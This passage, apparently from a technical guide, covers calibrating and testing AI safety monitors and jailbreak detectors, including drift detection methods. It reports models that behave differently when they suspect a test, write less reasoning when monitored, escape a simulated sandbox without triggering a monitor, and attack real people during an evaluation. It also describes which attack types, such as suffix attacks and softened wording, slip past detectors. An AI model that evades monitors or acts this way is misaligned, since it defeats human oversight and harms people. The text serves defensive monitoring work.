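This needs two sets of harmless conversations. The operator uses the first to find each monitor's threshold at every possible factor. On the second, the operator counts the conversations that at least one monitor flags, and chooses the largest factor for which (count + 1) / (sample size + 1) is at most 1%. A larger factor never removes a flag, so conformal risk control guarantees the 1% limit on the combined rate. The offset in Reflection AI's probe works similarly, moving two thresholds together until their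 combined false alarms meet one target.

Monitors don't need to divide a false alarm budget if the system flags a conversation only when all of them flag it. If the cyberattack monitor sends the conversations it flags to an LLM, and reviewers see only those the LLM also flags, the combined false alarm rate can't exceed the lower of the two monitors' rates. The first monitor could then flag 5% of harmless conversations, provided that the LLM clears at least four-fifths of them. The operator would pay for 5,000 LLM calls a day, and reviewers would get no more than 1,000 false flags.

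## Estimating how much harm a threshold misses

The thresholds so far came from harmless conversations, and the assistant logs nearly 100,000 of those a day. It logs only about ten harmful ones a day, so reviewers reading at random would have to read about 500,000 conversations, or five days of traffic, to find 50. Even 50 would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the monitor caught 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 72%. Most operators therefore borrow harmful examples from public collections of attacks, have red-teamers write them, or stage them in tests. These examples may be out of date or unlike what real attackers do. Operators can't use harmless reference data to measure how much harm a monitor misses, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of exactly 1% could miss most harm without their knowing.

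### Why a good ranking isn't enough

The operator needs to know the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 1%. To measure it, they set the threshold so that 1% of harmless conversations score above it, then calculate the share of harmful examples that do. Research papers often report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

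Suppose 95% of the assistant's harmless conversations score below 0.3. The other 5%, mostly from novelists, nurses and security staff, score between 0.7 and 0.9. Every harmful conversation scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A harmful conversation then outscores a harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless conversations has to be above 0.7, so it misses every harmful one. Lowering it to 0.35 would catch every harmful conversation but raise false flags from 1,000 to 5,000 a day.

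A second monitor might score half of the harmful conversations above every harmless one and score the other half no differently from harmless traffic. Its AUROC is only 0.75 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), yet at a 1% false alarm rate it catches just over half of the harm. A developer who compared the two monitors by AUROC would pick the first, which catches none of the harm at that rate.

The AUROC is misleading here because it averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates of 1% or less make up a hundredth of that average, so a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 can still detect nothing at the assistant's target false alarm rate.

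### Detection by type of attack

Tehabsim and colleagues found real cases of this when they tested their jailbreak detectors on twelve types of attack. The table gives results for MTK, with thresholds set to flag 5% of real users' prompts from ToxicChat. Each cell gives the detection rate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Type of attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
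| Suffix attack | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
| Translation | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
| Evolved templates | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| Jailbreaks found in the wild | 96.3% (0.981) | 93.8% (0.982) | 93.8% (0.985) | 72.5% (0.936) |
| Average of all twelve | 57.0% (0.935) | 74.2% (0.962) | 60.8% (0.943) | 55.4% (0.912) |

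On Llama-3, MTK ranked the suffix attack above a harmless prompt 92% of the time but caught only one attack prompt in 500. Which attacks the detector misses also depends on the model it protects. MTK caught every suffix attack on Mistral but missed most of the evolved templates, which it caught easily on both Llama models. An operator therefore can't rely on results from a different model.

The 500 suffix prompts all contained the same underlying request, so they were weaker evidence than 500 different requests would have been. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with 850 different requests, and MTK still detected only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffixes, it caught more than 93% of the same requests on both Llama models but only 6.7% on Vicuna, where it missed most of the plain requests too.

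Lowering the threshold slightly can catch some missed attacks but not others. On Llama-2, letting the false alarm rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of the suffix attack from 11.4% to 100%, because the attack's scores were packed just below the threshold. When scores are this close together, the measured detection rate can also vary widely depending on which examples are in the reference sample. For HiddenDetect on Llama-3, no practical threshold would help. Its AUROC for the suffix attack was 0.09, which means that it gave these attacks lower suspicion scores than most harmless prompts.

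At a 1% target, the highest average detection rate among the four detectors that read a model's internal signals was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK had a higher average AUROC than the probe on that model, 0.962 against 0.938, but caught only 17.4%. Windowed perplexity, which uses only the text, had an average AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60, barely better than chance, yet at the 1% target it caught every suffix attack on three of the four models. An operator could give it a small share of the false alarm budget to cover suffix attacks.

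All of these attacks were already public, and none was designed to evade the detectors. Attackers who adapt to a particular monitor would probably get more attacks past it.

### Adding examples of a missed attack

If MTK misses an attack, an obvious remedy is to include examples of that attack in the 800 harmful prompts in its stored comparison set. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts in the style of the suffix attack, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. After each replacement, they refitted the detector and reset the threshold to a 5% target. They averaged the results over three versions of the comparison set.

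| | Suffix attack: original set | Suffix attack: control | Suffix attack: suffix examples added | Other eleven types: original set | Other eleven types: control | Other eleven types: suffix examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
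| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, detection of the suffix attack rose from almost nothing to 100%, while average detection of the other types fell by six or seven percentage points. Llama-2 lost about as much on the other types with the control examples, so its loss probably came from removing the old examples. On Mistral, the detector caught fewer suffix attacks than before and lost most of its ability to catch anything else. An operator who patches a monitor this way needs to retest it on every type of attack, including the ones it used to catch.

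Detection can depend on which stored examples are randomly drawn for the comparison set. With the test prompts fixed, detection of the suffix attack on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across random draws, with a median of 30.3% over 50 seeds. The 100% in the first table came from the random seed in MTK's published code. By average AUROC, that seed ranked first of 50 on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why. Anyone adopting such a detector should build it several times with different draws and plan for the typical result.

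### Requests the model would have refused

A monitor that blocks a harmful request prevents no harm if the model would have refused it anyway. Karne therefore tested how well monitors catch the harmful requests that a model answers. He took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each, all with the same aim, using an LLM to write any version that was missing. LLM judges checked that the aim had not changed, and human annotators confirmed this on a sample. He then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model, and counted the version as answered if at least one reply complied.

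The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. With thresholds set to flag 1% of WildChat prompts, the monitors flagged a smaller share of requests as the wording softened. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. The table covers the indirect versions.

| Monitor | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Ratio |
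|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

The ratios for the text guards are fairly precise, except for Llama Guard 3, whose 95% interval runs from 4.0 to 12.9. The interval for gpt-oss-safeguard is 1.0 to 1.3, so it may have no gap on indirect requests, though it did have one on direct requests, where the ratio was 2.0.

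A test set made up mostly of refused requests makes a monitor look better than it is. In the direct wording, the model refused 576 of the 647 requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the whole set but only 35% of the 71 requests that the model answered. In the blunt wording, the model answered only 12 requests, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the set. The model refused 344 requests in the blunt wording but answered them in a softer one, and Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of these. The best monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153.

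To check whether the model answered the indirect requests because they were milder, Karne had two automatic graders judge each answer against the original request. Both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests. When he pooled the four text guards, the ratio was above 1 in every category of harm, including fraud and violence. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, the guards' ratios for indirect requests ranged from 1.0 to 3.4.

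Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, he shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations on indirect requests by the average difference between indirect and blunt versions, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%. Running more monitors helps little if they miss the same requests. All seven together, at a joint false alarm rate of 1%, missed 184 of the 344 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Raising the target false alarm rate to 10% narrowed the gap between refused and answered requests but didn't close it.

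Retraining worked better. After training on harmful requests in all three wordings, Qwen3Guard caught 98% of answered requests it had not seen before, up from 24%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. When Karne added harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data, the guard caught 89% of the answered requests and flagged only 1.1% of the indirect harmless prompts. The retrained guard flagged 9% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, compared with 0.4% for the original guard.

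Karne writes that catching a request the model would refuse "adds nothing". That is fair for a monitor that only blocks, but too strong for an operator who reviews whole conversations or accounts. A user whose blunt request is refused may try a softer one next, and a reviewer following up the first flag will see the second attempt. Either way, the operator should send each test request to their own assistant several times, with its usual system prompt, and report detection separately for the requests it answers. Karne used no system prompt, and all his requests were single messages in English.

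### Staged misbehaviour

With agents, the harm may start with the model instead of the user, as when an agent uses a password it was never meant to have. Real cases are scarce, so developers stage them by giving a model a task and a chance to misbehave, then recording what it does. These recordings are a representative sample of live misbehaviour only if the model acts the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

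Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes results from models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested before their release. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. The same account mentions an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that they are being monitored. The reasoning available to a monitor could therefore be quite different in a staged run than in live use.

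A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. An audit by Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says almost nothing about how those choices changed. The direction of the change matters for a detection rate. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the recordings will lack the kinds of harm it would do in live use. If it misbehaves openly because it thinks nothing is real, the harm in the recordings will be easier to catch than live harm.

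Staged misbehaviour is still worth collecting. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A monitor's operator can use such runs as valid examples of harm, but they don't show how common each kind of harm is in live use.

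If every harmful example is staged and every harmless one comes from live logs, a probe could separate the two by detecting signs of a test. It would then have an excellent detection rate on the staged examples but not on real harm. To check for this, the operator can run the same scenarios without the temptation to cause harm. If the monitor flags many of these harmless runs, it is probably responding to the staging.

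Staged examples also go out of date as models improve. In another AISI test, models tried to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. An operator who had tested the monitor on the earlier models' attempts would have expected far fewer misses. In the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

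### Planning for attacks that nobody has collected

A single detection rate for all attacks depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of one type and 10% of another. On a test set with 80 examples of the first and 20 of the second, it catches 74%. Once attackers learn which type works and stop using the other, the same monitor at the same threshold catches 10%. The live mix is unknown unless reviewers also label some of the conversations the monitor didn't flag, so the operator should report a detection rate for each type.

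Each of these rates needs a confidence interval, because some types have very few examples. On Llama-2, MTK caught 14 of 19 prompts from one persuasion attack, or 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 91%. A monitor that catches 20 out of 20 examples could still miss up to 14% of that type.

The operator can also set the threshold using the type of harm that the monitor detects worst. The conformal rule works on harmful examples too, counting up from the lowest score. With 49 examples of a type, a new one has a 10 in 50 chance of scoring below the tenth-lowest, so a threshold at that score misses at most 20% of the type on average. Suppose the tenth-lowest scores are 0.86 for fraud, 0.84 for weapons and 0.55 for a suffix attack. A threshold of 0.55 then limits average misses to 20% for each type and for any mixture of them. If 4% of harmless conversations score above 0.55, this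 threshold produces 4,000 false flags a day. An operator who can't review that many could have an LLM check the extra flags, or keep the threshold at 0.83 and record that the monitor is weak against suffix attacks.

None of this covers a type of attack that is missing from the collection. The best available substitute is to hold out one attack type at a time, build the monitor and set its threshold without that type, and test the monitor on it. A random split would put examples of every type on both sides, so it can't show how the monitor would treat a new type.

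Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* to study whether a defender can tell that attackers have switched to an unfamiliar method. The study covered eleven attack methods and four open models. For each incoming attack prompt, the detector reads the protected model's activations and computes a conformal p-value for each known method, which measures how typical the prompt is of that method. One version, Persist-3, averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm when even the best-fitting known method fits poorly three times in a row. The other, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

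Qian and colleagues chose both thresholds using known methods only. On validation data, they allowed alarms on at most 1% of streams from a single known method and at most 5% of streams that switched from one known method to another. When a stream switched to the held-out method, Persist-3 detected the switch 45.8% of the time and SR-DKW 64.8%. The 95% intervals are wide, at 33.5–62.7% and 49.0–79.3%, because they resampled the eleven methods instead of the individual streams. That is the right choice for predicting how the detector will perform on another new method, since the study has only eleven examples of one.

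The methods that most resembled a known one were the hardest to recognise as new. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known method was 0.98. Failing to recognise a method as new matters less if a monitor built on the known method also catches similar ones, but the operator would have to test that.

Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks to see how much protection the alarms would add. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to stricter review. MTK alone stopped 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Llama-2. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and SR-DKW to 49.7%. For every 100 extra prompts sent for review, the system stopped seven or eight more of these attacks, assuming the review never fails.

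These streams contained only attack prompts, whereas about ten in 100,000 of the assistant's conversations are harmful. The method would therefore make more sense for an account already under suspicion than for the traffic as a whole. Attackers can also disrupt it by mixing attack methods. When streams alternated between a known and an unknown attack method every 12 prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the unknown stretches, compared with 8% when they alternated every three prompts.

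## Detecting changes in live scores without labels

Suppose the assistant's operator compares each day's 100,000 scores with the frozen reference scores, using a statistical test that gives a false drift alarm 5% of the time. If the traffic never changes and the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false drift alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, within 30 days and 99% within 90 days. Testing more often raises this chance, and a system that repeats the comparison after every conversation runs 100,000 tests a day.

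The operator could split the 5% equally among a fixed number of tests, which would give thirty daily tests 0.17% each. But monitoring has no planned end, so the daily shares have to shrink over time. For example, day *j* could get 5%/(*j*(*j* + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 5%. Day 1 then gets 2.5% and day 30 gets 0.005%, so a change on day 30 has to be about twice as large as one on day 1 to set off an alarm.

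Alternatively, the operator can accept occasional false drift alarms and control the average time between them, as control charts do. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that no rule can have both a finite average time to a false alarm and a chance below 100% of ever raising one. If a rule has any chance of never raising a false alarm, its average time to one is infinite. A long average also doesn't rule out early false alarms. A rule that raises one on day 1 half the time, and on day 2,000 otherwise, averages about 1,000 days.

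### A sliding window

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic measures how far apart two sets of scores are. Leong applies it to a live stream in four steps:

1. For every possible score *x*, compute the share of reference scores at or below *x*.
2. After each new output, compute the same share for the latest 100 live scores.
3. Find the *x* at which the two shares differ most. That difference is the KS statistic.
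4. Raise a drift alarm if it exceeds a fixed alarm level.

If 90% of the reference scores but only 70% of the latest 100 live scores are at or below 0.2, the two cumulative distributions differ by 0.20 at that score. The KS statistic is the largest such difference at any score, so it is at least 0.20.

For a single comparison at the 5% significance level, the textbook alarm level is about 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*w*), where *n* is the number of reference scores and *w* is the window size. With 500 reference scores and a window of 100, that is 0.149. This is too low for a sliding window, because every new output adds another chance of a false alarm. Leong therefore replays 50 streams of harmless prompts through the detector, records the highest KS statistic in each, and sets the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those maxima. For one classifier, this gave 0.187 with 500 reference scores and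 0.292 with 100. The gap of 0.20 would therefore set off an alarm with 500 reference scores but not with 100.

This is calibration on the maximum again, with whole streams in place of conversations. It has the same weakness, because the alarm level covers only streams as long as the replayed ones. An operator who wants a 5% chance of a false drift alarm per month needs at least 19 harmless months to replay, and few systems have that much history. The operator should also replay the conversations in their original order. Shuffling them breaks up bursts from a single user, which still occur in live traffic, so the alarm level comes out too low.

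At 100,000 conversations a day, a window of 100 covers about 86 seconds. Comparing each such window with a whole week of reference data would detect the difference between morning and evening users many times a day. A more sensible window for the assistant is a full day, or an hour compared with the same hour in the reference week. When a day of live scores is compared with all 700,000 scores from the week of silent running, the samples are so large that a gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant, although it may be too small to matter.

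### Cumulative sums

A sliding window discards old evidence, so a small change that never produces a large gap within one window can last indefinitely without an alarm. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps adding up small deviations. Let *z*ₜ be the latest measurement in standard deviations above its reference mean. The sum starts at 0 and follows the recursion

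*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − 0.5).

Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum fall on average while nothing has changed. The maximum keeps the sum from going below zero, so a long period without change doesn't delay the next alarm. The operator raises an alarm when *C*ₜ passes a set level, such as 4.

Suppose the assistant averages 1,000 flags a day with a standard deviation of 31, and the counts on five successive days are 1,040, 1,050, 1,030, 1,060 and 1,040. None exceeds the control limit of 1,094, but the cumulative sum rises from 0.8 to 1.9, 2.4, 3.8 and 4.6, triggering an alarm on the fifth day. For independent, normally distributed counts, this rule gives a false alarm about every 340 days and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation in about eight days. The control chart in the first section had a similar false alarm rate but took about 44 days to detect the same rise.

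A CUSUM needs an accurate assumed mean because any error in the mean is added to its total every day. A threshold set on 10,000 conversations may flag 1,031 harmless conversations a day instead of 1,000. A CUSUM centred on 1,000 would then raise an alarm after about eight days, even if nothing had changed. The operator should take the mean from several weeks of live counts, after checking that nothing else changed in that time.

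Scores for single conversations are also harder to monitor because most are near 0 and a few are very high. If harmless scores average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1, one novelist's conversation that scores 0.9 adds 8 to the sum, which is enough to set off an alarm. Using daily counts or replacing each score with its rank avoids this.

### Betting against the reference

The alarm level of a conformal test martingale doesn't depend on how long the operator plans to monitor. Each live score gets a conformal p-value from its rank among the reference scores, as in *ConformalGuard*, with higher scores getting smaller p-values. These p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small ones become more common if live scores rise.

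The test bets on small p-values with imaginary money. It starts with a wealth of 1 and after each conversation multiplies the wealth by

*k* *p*^(*k* − 1),

where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator fixes in advance. For a maximum false alarm probability of *a*, the alarm level is 1/*a*. With *k* = 0.3 and *a* = 5%, the alarm level is 20 and the multipliers are:

| p-value | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
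|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth multiplied by | 38 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.3 |

Two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 7.5 and then to 57, which is above the alarm threshold of 20. If an ordinary conversation with *p* = 0.5 came between them, the wealth would go to 7.5, 3.7 and then 28, which would still trigger the alarm.

For evenly spread p-values, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality, which also underlies the e-valuator, states that

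P(wealth ever reaches 1/*a*) ≤ *a*.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. A fair game can't raise average wealth above the initial 1, whatever the stopping rule. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, their wealth alone would bring the average above 1. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every conversation for years, and the total chance of a false drift alarm stays at or below 5%.

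The guarantee makes late changes slower to detect. Although the average multiplier is 1, wealth shrinks in a typical run because rare large wins balance many small losses. With *k* = 0.3, it typically shrinks by about 40% per harmless conversation. After 100 of them, wealth is around 10⁻²², and raising it to 20 would take about 27 consecutive p-values of 0.01. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, with a single bet of this kind, the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

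The remedy is to keep starting new bets. In the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, the operator stakes one new unit before every conversation and tracks the total,

*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁) × *k* *p*ₜ^(*k* − 1).

A bet that starts just before the change has no old losses to recover, so the operator stakes one new unit at each conversation. The bets are fair while conversations are harmless, so after *t* harmless conversations their total value averages *t*. A false alarm at a total of *c* therefore takes at least *c* conversations on average. For one false drift alarm a month, the assistant's operator would set *c* at 3 million, which eight p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough to reach. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also show that, for their version, the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* conversations is at most *m*/*c*, which here is 3.3% for the first day.

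To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the operator must shrink the new stakes so that they never total more than 1, as with the daily allowances. In a simulation with *k* = 0.15, this restarted version detected the latest changes about 350 times sooner than the single bet.

The choice of *k* determines how small a change the test can detect. Suppose a share of live traffic starts getting p-values of 0.001 and the rest stays the same. With *k* = 0.3, that share must exceed about 12% before wealth tends to grow. With *k* = 0.9, about 1% is enough, but wealth grows more slowly than with *k* = 0.3 when the change is large. An operator who doesn't know what to expect can divide each stake among several values of *k*. The combined game is still fair, and the bet that suits the change soon makes up most of the total.

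### Reusing one reference set

Ville's inequality requires every bet to be fair given everything that came before. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) meets this condition by computing a p-value for each new score from its rank among all the scores so far, including live ones. If all the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. But after a change, the new scores enter the comparison set and gradually stop looking unusual. In one of the paper's tests, the data switched from white wines to red. The wealth of one martingale stopped growing about 900 red wines after the switch, because red wines were no longer unusual in the comparison set.

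A frozen reference avoids that problem but weakens the guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that p-values from one fixed reference set are positively dependent because they all share its peculiarities. Suppose an operator's 999 reference conversations happen to include too few high-scoring ones, so that 1.7% of harmless live conversations get a p-value of 0.01 or less. Every bet on small p-values then has a slight advantage for as long as that reference set is used.

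Leong measured this effect in a simulation of a related betting test for a change in the average score. On harmless streams of 500 outputs, with a 5% limit, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the test used the true average. It was between 1.0% and 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores, and between 0.2% and 2.2% with one estimated from 2,000. All of these rates are within the limit, but the error in the estimated average has far longer to accumulate in a stream that runs for months.

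Leong's conformal martingale uses *k* = 0.3 and keeps 50 bets running at once. He says its guarantee is unproved when the reference set is reused, and would cover only 50 outputs even if the bets were fair. In his tests, it raised false alarms on at most 1.0% of harmless streams. He built those streams by resampling the same 500 reference scores, so no harmless score could fall outside the reference range.

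Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) constructs more cautious p-values that are valid for most reference sets, with a chosen confidence. It resembles the stricter of the two threshold rules for single outputs.
- *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) replaces the alarm level of 1/*a* with one computed from the ranks of reference results. For a whole stream, the operator can replay harmless streams and record the highest wealth in each. This uses the actual behaviour of the wealth, but it brings back the need for replays as long as the monitoring period.
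- Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, prove that a test of their own, which also reuses one reference set, keeps the intended average time between false alarms as the reference set grows without limit. In their experiments, 30 reference examples were enough.

None of them helps if harmless traffic isn't exchangeable with the reference. Xie suggests that for LLM systems it may be more relevant to ask whether the distribution of the next score, given the past, has changed. A less ambitious precaution is to test only one conversation per user per day, which removes most of the dependence that a single heavy user creates.

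### Leong's 800 test runs

In June 2026, Leong published the largest test of these methods on safety classifiers, and he has since corrected the code and rerun the test. Two of the four classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models fine-tuned to recognise harmful prompts. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are LLMs with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of a different kind. There were 800 runs, covering every combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of replacement prompt, 20 random seeds and two window sizes.

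Leong counted a run as a control-validated detection if the KS window raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on a separate harmless stream. This happened in 86.8% of runs. The mean delay was 39.7 outputs with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. For the assistant, 40 outputs would be about 35 seconds of traffic. The table gives the mean delay for each combination, averaged over both window sizes.

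| Prompts after the switch | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts with harmful passages | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Adversarial suffixes were the slowest change to detect with DeBERTa but among the fastest with the two LLMs. The detection delay on one monitor is therefore weak evidence of the delay on another.

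Every stream with a switch eventually set off an alarm, so none of the 106 failures was a missed change. In 68 of the failed runs the alarm came before the switch, and in 45 the separate harmless stream set off an alarm (seven runs had both faults). False alarm rates on the harmless streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. The rates may vary this much because each alarm level depended on the highest few of only 50 maxima, but Leong didn't test this.

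The 86.8% would not carry over to ordinary traffic, because the changes were so extreme. The stream went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in a single step, whereas about one in 10,000 of the assistant's conversations is harmful. The long texts were an exception, because the software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300. They are not useful evidence, though, since the detector was responding to the filler. The true false alarm rates may also be higher than measured, because the calibration and control streams came from the same 1,000 harmless prompts, and one calibration stream was identical to the control stream.

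### Small changes and mixed traffic

Leong also simulated changes that affect only a small share of the traffic. He set each detector to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless streams and tested it on 20 streams of 5,000 outputs for each share. The third detector in the table is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which averages all past scores but gives recent ones more weight.

| Detector | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Mean delay at that share | Mean delay at a 12% share |
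|---|---|---|---|
| KS window of 100 | 20% | 365 outputs | 1,421 outputs (55% of streams detected) |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 outputs | 88 outputs |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 outputs | 97 outputs |

If 4% of outputs shift, only about four in a window of 100 are different. They move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.04, far less than the KS alarm level. A CUSUM accumulates the evidence from these small shifts over time until it reaches its alarm level. Detection would be harder in practice than in the simulation, where Leong drew the scores from a bell curve and started every detector at the exact moment of the change. The actual false alarm rates were also unequal, at 8% for KS, 6% for the CUSUM and 4% for the EWMA.

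The size of the reference set can matter more than the choice of test. An earlier version of the paper reported that a betting test detected weak changes better than KS, but the betting test had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. Leong has since withdrawn the claim. When 30% of the traffic shifted gradually, KS detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams with the smaller reference set and in all 10 with the larger one. With equal reference data, KS was also faster, needing 72 outputs to detect the shift compared with 123 for the betting test.

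Even a 4% share would be 4,000 of the assistant's conversations a day. Suppose harmful conversations rise from 10 to 200 a day, as in the earlier news example. They would then be 0.2% of traffic and could move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.002. With 10,000 reference conversations, a KS test on a full day of scores needs a gap of about 0.014 to detect a change, and more live data would barely lower that threshold because the size of the reference set limits it. But if the monitor catches 60% of the harmful conversations, the daily flag count rises from about 1,006 to 1,120, an increase of more than three standard deviations if flags are independent. An operator worried about rare harm should therefore track the flag count as well as the whole distribution.

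The most serious practical problem is that varied harmless prompts can cause false alarms. Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. With an alarm level set on a single source, the KS window's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. If these rates apply to streams of 500 outputs, the length of the harmless streams in his main study, the assistant would go from about 9 false drift alarms a day to 47. Creative writing was the main cause. Leong had already removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, but the remaining ones still had an unusual distribution of scores.

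Setting the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. The CUSUM gave false alarms on nearly every mixed stream in one run, but showed almost no increase (6.1% to 6.6%) in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong couldn't reconcile the two. The CUSUM's advantage on small changes therefore justifies testing it on the operator's own traffic, but not yet relying on it.

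### What a drift alarm doesn't show

A drift alarm means that the scores have changed, not necessarily that the monitor is making more mistakes. Sometimes the change reflects an improvement. Zhou and colleagues monitored an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Their detectors quickly found a change in the drafts and in how doctors edited them. Doctors needed to do less restructuring and remove less irrelevant content, and many said the update was an improvement. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, warn that treating every shift in the data as a loss of performance leads to unnecessary retraining.

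Errors can also rise while the scores stay the same. Leong used 22 adversarial suffixes that had made DeBERTa classify harmful prompts as safe. Most of these prompts scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless ones, and the KS window on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A successful attack on a monitor leaves its scores looking normal. The same happens without an attacker when an everyday word becomes a drug's street name.

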